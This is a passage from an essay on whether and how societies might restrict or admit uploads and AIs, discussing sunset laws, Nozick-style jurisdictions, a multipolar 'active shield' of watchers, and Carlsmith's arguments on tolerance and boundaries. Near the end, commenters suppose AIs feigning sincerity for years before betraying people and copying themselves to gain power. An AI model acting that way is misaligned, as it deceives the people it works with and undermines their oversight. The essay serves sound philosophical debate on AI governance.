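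In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues more generally that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless somebody renews them, because AGI might one day enforce commitments for ever. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years and that enforcing it for longer was "an act of force and not of right". His modern example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

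MacAskill thinks temporary commitments especially suit AI rights, where nobody yet knows the right answer to questions such as whether the law should treat uploads as humans or as digital beings. He also expects companies to train their AI systems not to ask for rights, so a legislature that waited for requests might never receive one.

He suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. This would matter to the uploads because a ten-year exclusion would last 10,000 years for them if they ran a thousand times faster than a brain. But their supporters could make the law expire sooner by running pointless calculations, so officials would have to decide which computation counted.

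A temporary ban should also protect the beings it excludes. If the landlord is allowed to delete the 500 during the ten years, the ban could be permanent for them. The state could deny them votes and property for now but forbid anyone from destroying their files. An expiry date is risky for something like a mirror bacterium, because the ban could lapse if legislators can't agree to renew it.

MacAskill also proposes rules that take effect only once a condition is met, such as restrictions on space resources that apply when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A limit on uploads could similarly begin when they made up 1% of the population. It would leave the 500 alone while they were few, and people could agree on it before anyone knew who would benefit.

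### Separate jurisdictions with a shared minimum

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argues that no single community would be best for everyone because people want different things. He proposes a framework within which people could form many communities with different rules. Utopia, You Are Standing in It!'s *Robert Nozick’s framework for utopias* (2014) says this framework depends on people being free to leave a community and to start another if they dislike all the existing ones. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* stresses that nobody knows enough to predict which communities will work, so people have to try them and invite others to join. Nozick would limit the state above these communities to protecting individual rights.

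If this framework included uploads, the 500 would need only one jurisdiction to accept them. That jurisdiction could let them vote even if its neighbours did not. The neighbours would learn from the result, which would be impossible under a worldwide ban or universal admission.

The right to leave is harder to guarantee for an upload than for a human, because an upload emigrates by sending a file, and her old jurisdiction could keep a copy and put it to work. The shared minimum would therefore have to require the old jurisdiction to give up every copy she didn't want to leave behind. She would also need enough money to pay for computing in her new home. Some critics of Nozick think his framework would in practice lead to capitalism without a welfare state, where an upload who couldn't pay for computing would stop running.

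Separate jurisdictions don't protect against harms that cross borders. A mirror bacterium that escaped in one country would threaten every other, so the minimum rules shared by all jurisdictions would have to forbid making one anywhere. But frightened governments might keep adding to those rules until they amounted to a worldwide ban on new kinds of beings.

Somebody also has to enforce the rules. The Foresight Institute proposes a multipolar active shield, whose parts belong to different powers and watch each other as well as the public. If one part used force illegitimately, the rest would jointly shut it down. Peterson and colleagues call this "a mutually-watching system of watchers" and expect it to hold an effective monopoly of force. It might therefore still be a singleton by Bostrom's broad definition, but no single member could change its rules.

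Dividing control of a shield could make it much less likely to become corrupt. Suppose a shield with one part has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt during a century (an invented figure). If nine independent parts, each with that same chance, share control and corruption succeeds only when it reaches at least five of them, the chance falls to about 0.09%. But if all nine run the same faulty software, one flaw could corrupt them all, and the chance returns to 10%. A shared prejudice would also remove the protection. If all nine powers think uploads are abominations, none will see anything wrong when the others delete them.

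The institute acknowledges that one power might finish its shield early and strike first, or that its rivals might attack because they feared it would, and it has no simple answer to this. It also admits to a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". Any power able to build a restrained shield could also build an unrestrained one, and there is some historical reason for the fear. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, developed a prototype called ThinThread that would decrypt data about people only if a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections.

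A state can combine these designs, for example by letting the 500 own their servers now, requiring a license for copying, and barring them from voting for ten years. They could look for better terms in another jurisdiction if they found these insulting.

### Where would distrust stop?

Any of these rules could become a general ban if the people in charge of it trusted hardly anyone. Carlsmith thinks a well-known argument about AI risk tends to lead people toward that kind of distrust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that value is fragile, meaning that if a very powerful agent reshaped the universe to suit goals even slightly different from human values, the result could be worth almost nothing. An AI would therefore need almost exactly the right values before anyone could safely give it that much power.

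Carlsmith points out that the argument applies to humans too. Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future include a single perfect experience repeated forever and a population living inside simulations, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with either. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, might prefer an empty universe. Even one person's values may shift a little when she reads a book or falls in love. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that nobody can be trusted to rule except the person making it, and only while her values stay as they are.

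Carlsmith makes clear that Yudkowsky doesn't accept this conclusion. One could avoid it by showing that humans, unlike AIs, would come to agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith considers this a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. In a lecture on his essays, Carlsmith (2024) also warns against rejecting a claim merely because it could justify something frightening. Powerful agents with different values may be dangerous, even if tyrants want people to believe it.

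He suggests treating the problem as more about power than values. Humans have never agreed about what the universe is for. They can live together partly because checks and balances stop anyone from becoming dictator, so they don't need to know what a stranger would do with unlimited power. Anyone who barred uploads because they might come to want different things would have the same reason to bar immigrants or children. A limit on how much power any agent can gather would apply equally to all these groups.

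A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay supports this by comparison with ordinary population growth. Each new person has different values and slightly reduces everybody else's share of power, but the reader doubts that anyone would be better off if the Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The reader thinks the same could be true of adding many AIs of roughly human ability, except for AIs that are warlike or that naturally band together against humans, which are the cases a shield is meant for.

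### Niceness, liberalism and boundaries

*Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith, 2024) describes a better way to treat agents with different values. Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. A nice agent gives some weight to what others want, simply because they want it. Liberalism adds boundaries within which people may do as they like, even if someone else could make better use of their time and money.

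He imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, and their backyards are full of neatly stacked boxes. Nobody would be justified in stopping them. Then, through honest work, they become richer and more numerous than everyone else combined. Other people keep large, secure backyards, but most of the universe will become paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though he distinguishes it sharply from an invasion. People may use force against an aggressor when it is necessary and proportionate, but the sect has attacked nobody. Others may compete with it for unclaimed territory without treating it as an enemy, as one country might race another to settle empty land. Bostrom's taxes and subsidies would be milder than force, but Carlsmith leaves open how heavily it would be fair to tax a rich paperclip lover.

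On this view, a defensive prohibition should protect boundaries without enforcing tastes. Carlsmith thinks AIs that already share our world and have moral status should normally have some influence over it, even if their values differ from ours. He is also unusually open to tolerating sophisticated agents that might not be conscious, partly because he doubts that current ideas of consciousness can carry so much moral weight. Allowing the 500 uploads would be easy to justify, since they have human origins and have violated nobody's boundaries.

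Carlsmith thinks privacy should not protect people who abuse digital minds on their own computers, just as it does not protect parents who torture a child at home. But enforcing this might require inspecting private computers, and he expects new conflicts over where the boundary of privacy should be.

Tolerance also depends on power, because a boundary holds only if others respect it or someone can enforce it. Many of liberalism's practical benefits arise between agents of roughly equal power. Carlsmith accepts that humans will probably fare badly if agents who care nothing for them hold nearly all the power. He hopes there will be a period when humans and AIs are more evenly matched, and that a fair offer could then give AIs a reason to cooperate. This is close to Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI rights.

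Tolerance alone would also not prevent a future like the ones Bostrom feared, without love, joy or even consciousness. So Carlsmith thinks those who care about such things must keep enough power to preserve them.

### Can anyone keep the boundaries in place?

The researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, listed reasons why enforceable boundaries might be possible only temporarily, though he took no firm position. Tiny machines that ignore boundaries may be easier to build than machines that defend them. An AI that wants allies can copy itself instead of earning anyone's trust. Few humans can pretend to be sincere for years and then betray their friends at the best moment, but an AI might do it easily. Another commenter, Seth Herd, similarly argued that in many situations tolerance will get people killed if the other side is only pretending to return it.

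These objections are strongest against a rule that relies on good conduct alone. They are reasons to limit copying and to avoid letting any newcomer gain overwhelming power just because it has a good record.

In reply to part of Byrnes's worry, Carl Shulman suggested that two AIs that can't verify each other's motives could openly build a third to enforce their agreement, then gradually hand their resources over to it. This arrangement resembles a shared shield on a small scale. It would help humans only if they could check the third AI as thoroughly as the other two AIs could.

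A commenter called tailcalled doubted that people could agree on which boundaries count. Parents may override a child's wishes about food, school and vaccination, and people distinguish this from abuse by judging harm, which they argue about endlessly. Tailcalled also feared that someone could mass-produce the simplest entity whose boundaries others must respect.

The seriousness of that second problem depends on what the protection costs. If the state promised uploads only protection from attack, another million copies would add little to anyone else's burden, but if it promised each upload a server, it would face the bankruptcy that Bostrom predicted for a state that guaranteed an income to uploads who copied freely. A shared minimum can therefore offer generous protection from attack, but it has to limit either copying or what each copy may claim.

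Wei Dai, another commenter, gave a reason to delay sharing any power. People can give it away later but may not be able to get it back. For example, our descendants might discover after a very long study of ethics that one moral view is right, but by then AIs with other values might control most of the universe.

Carlsmith answered that this reasoning would also let the programmers of the first powerful AI keep all power from the rest of humanity until they had finished thinking. Wei Dai replied that the cases differ because other people would distrust the programmers and fight them, and because small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions alone. He said that humanity as a whole has made philosophical progress, but that there is no similar evidence about AIs, and that he would reconsider if such evidence appeared. His second reason does little to exclude the 500 uploads, who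 would share humanity's record of progress.
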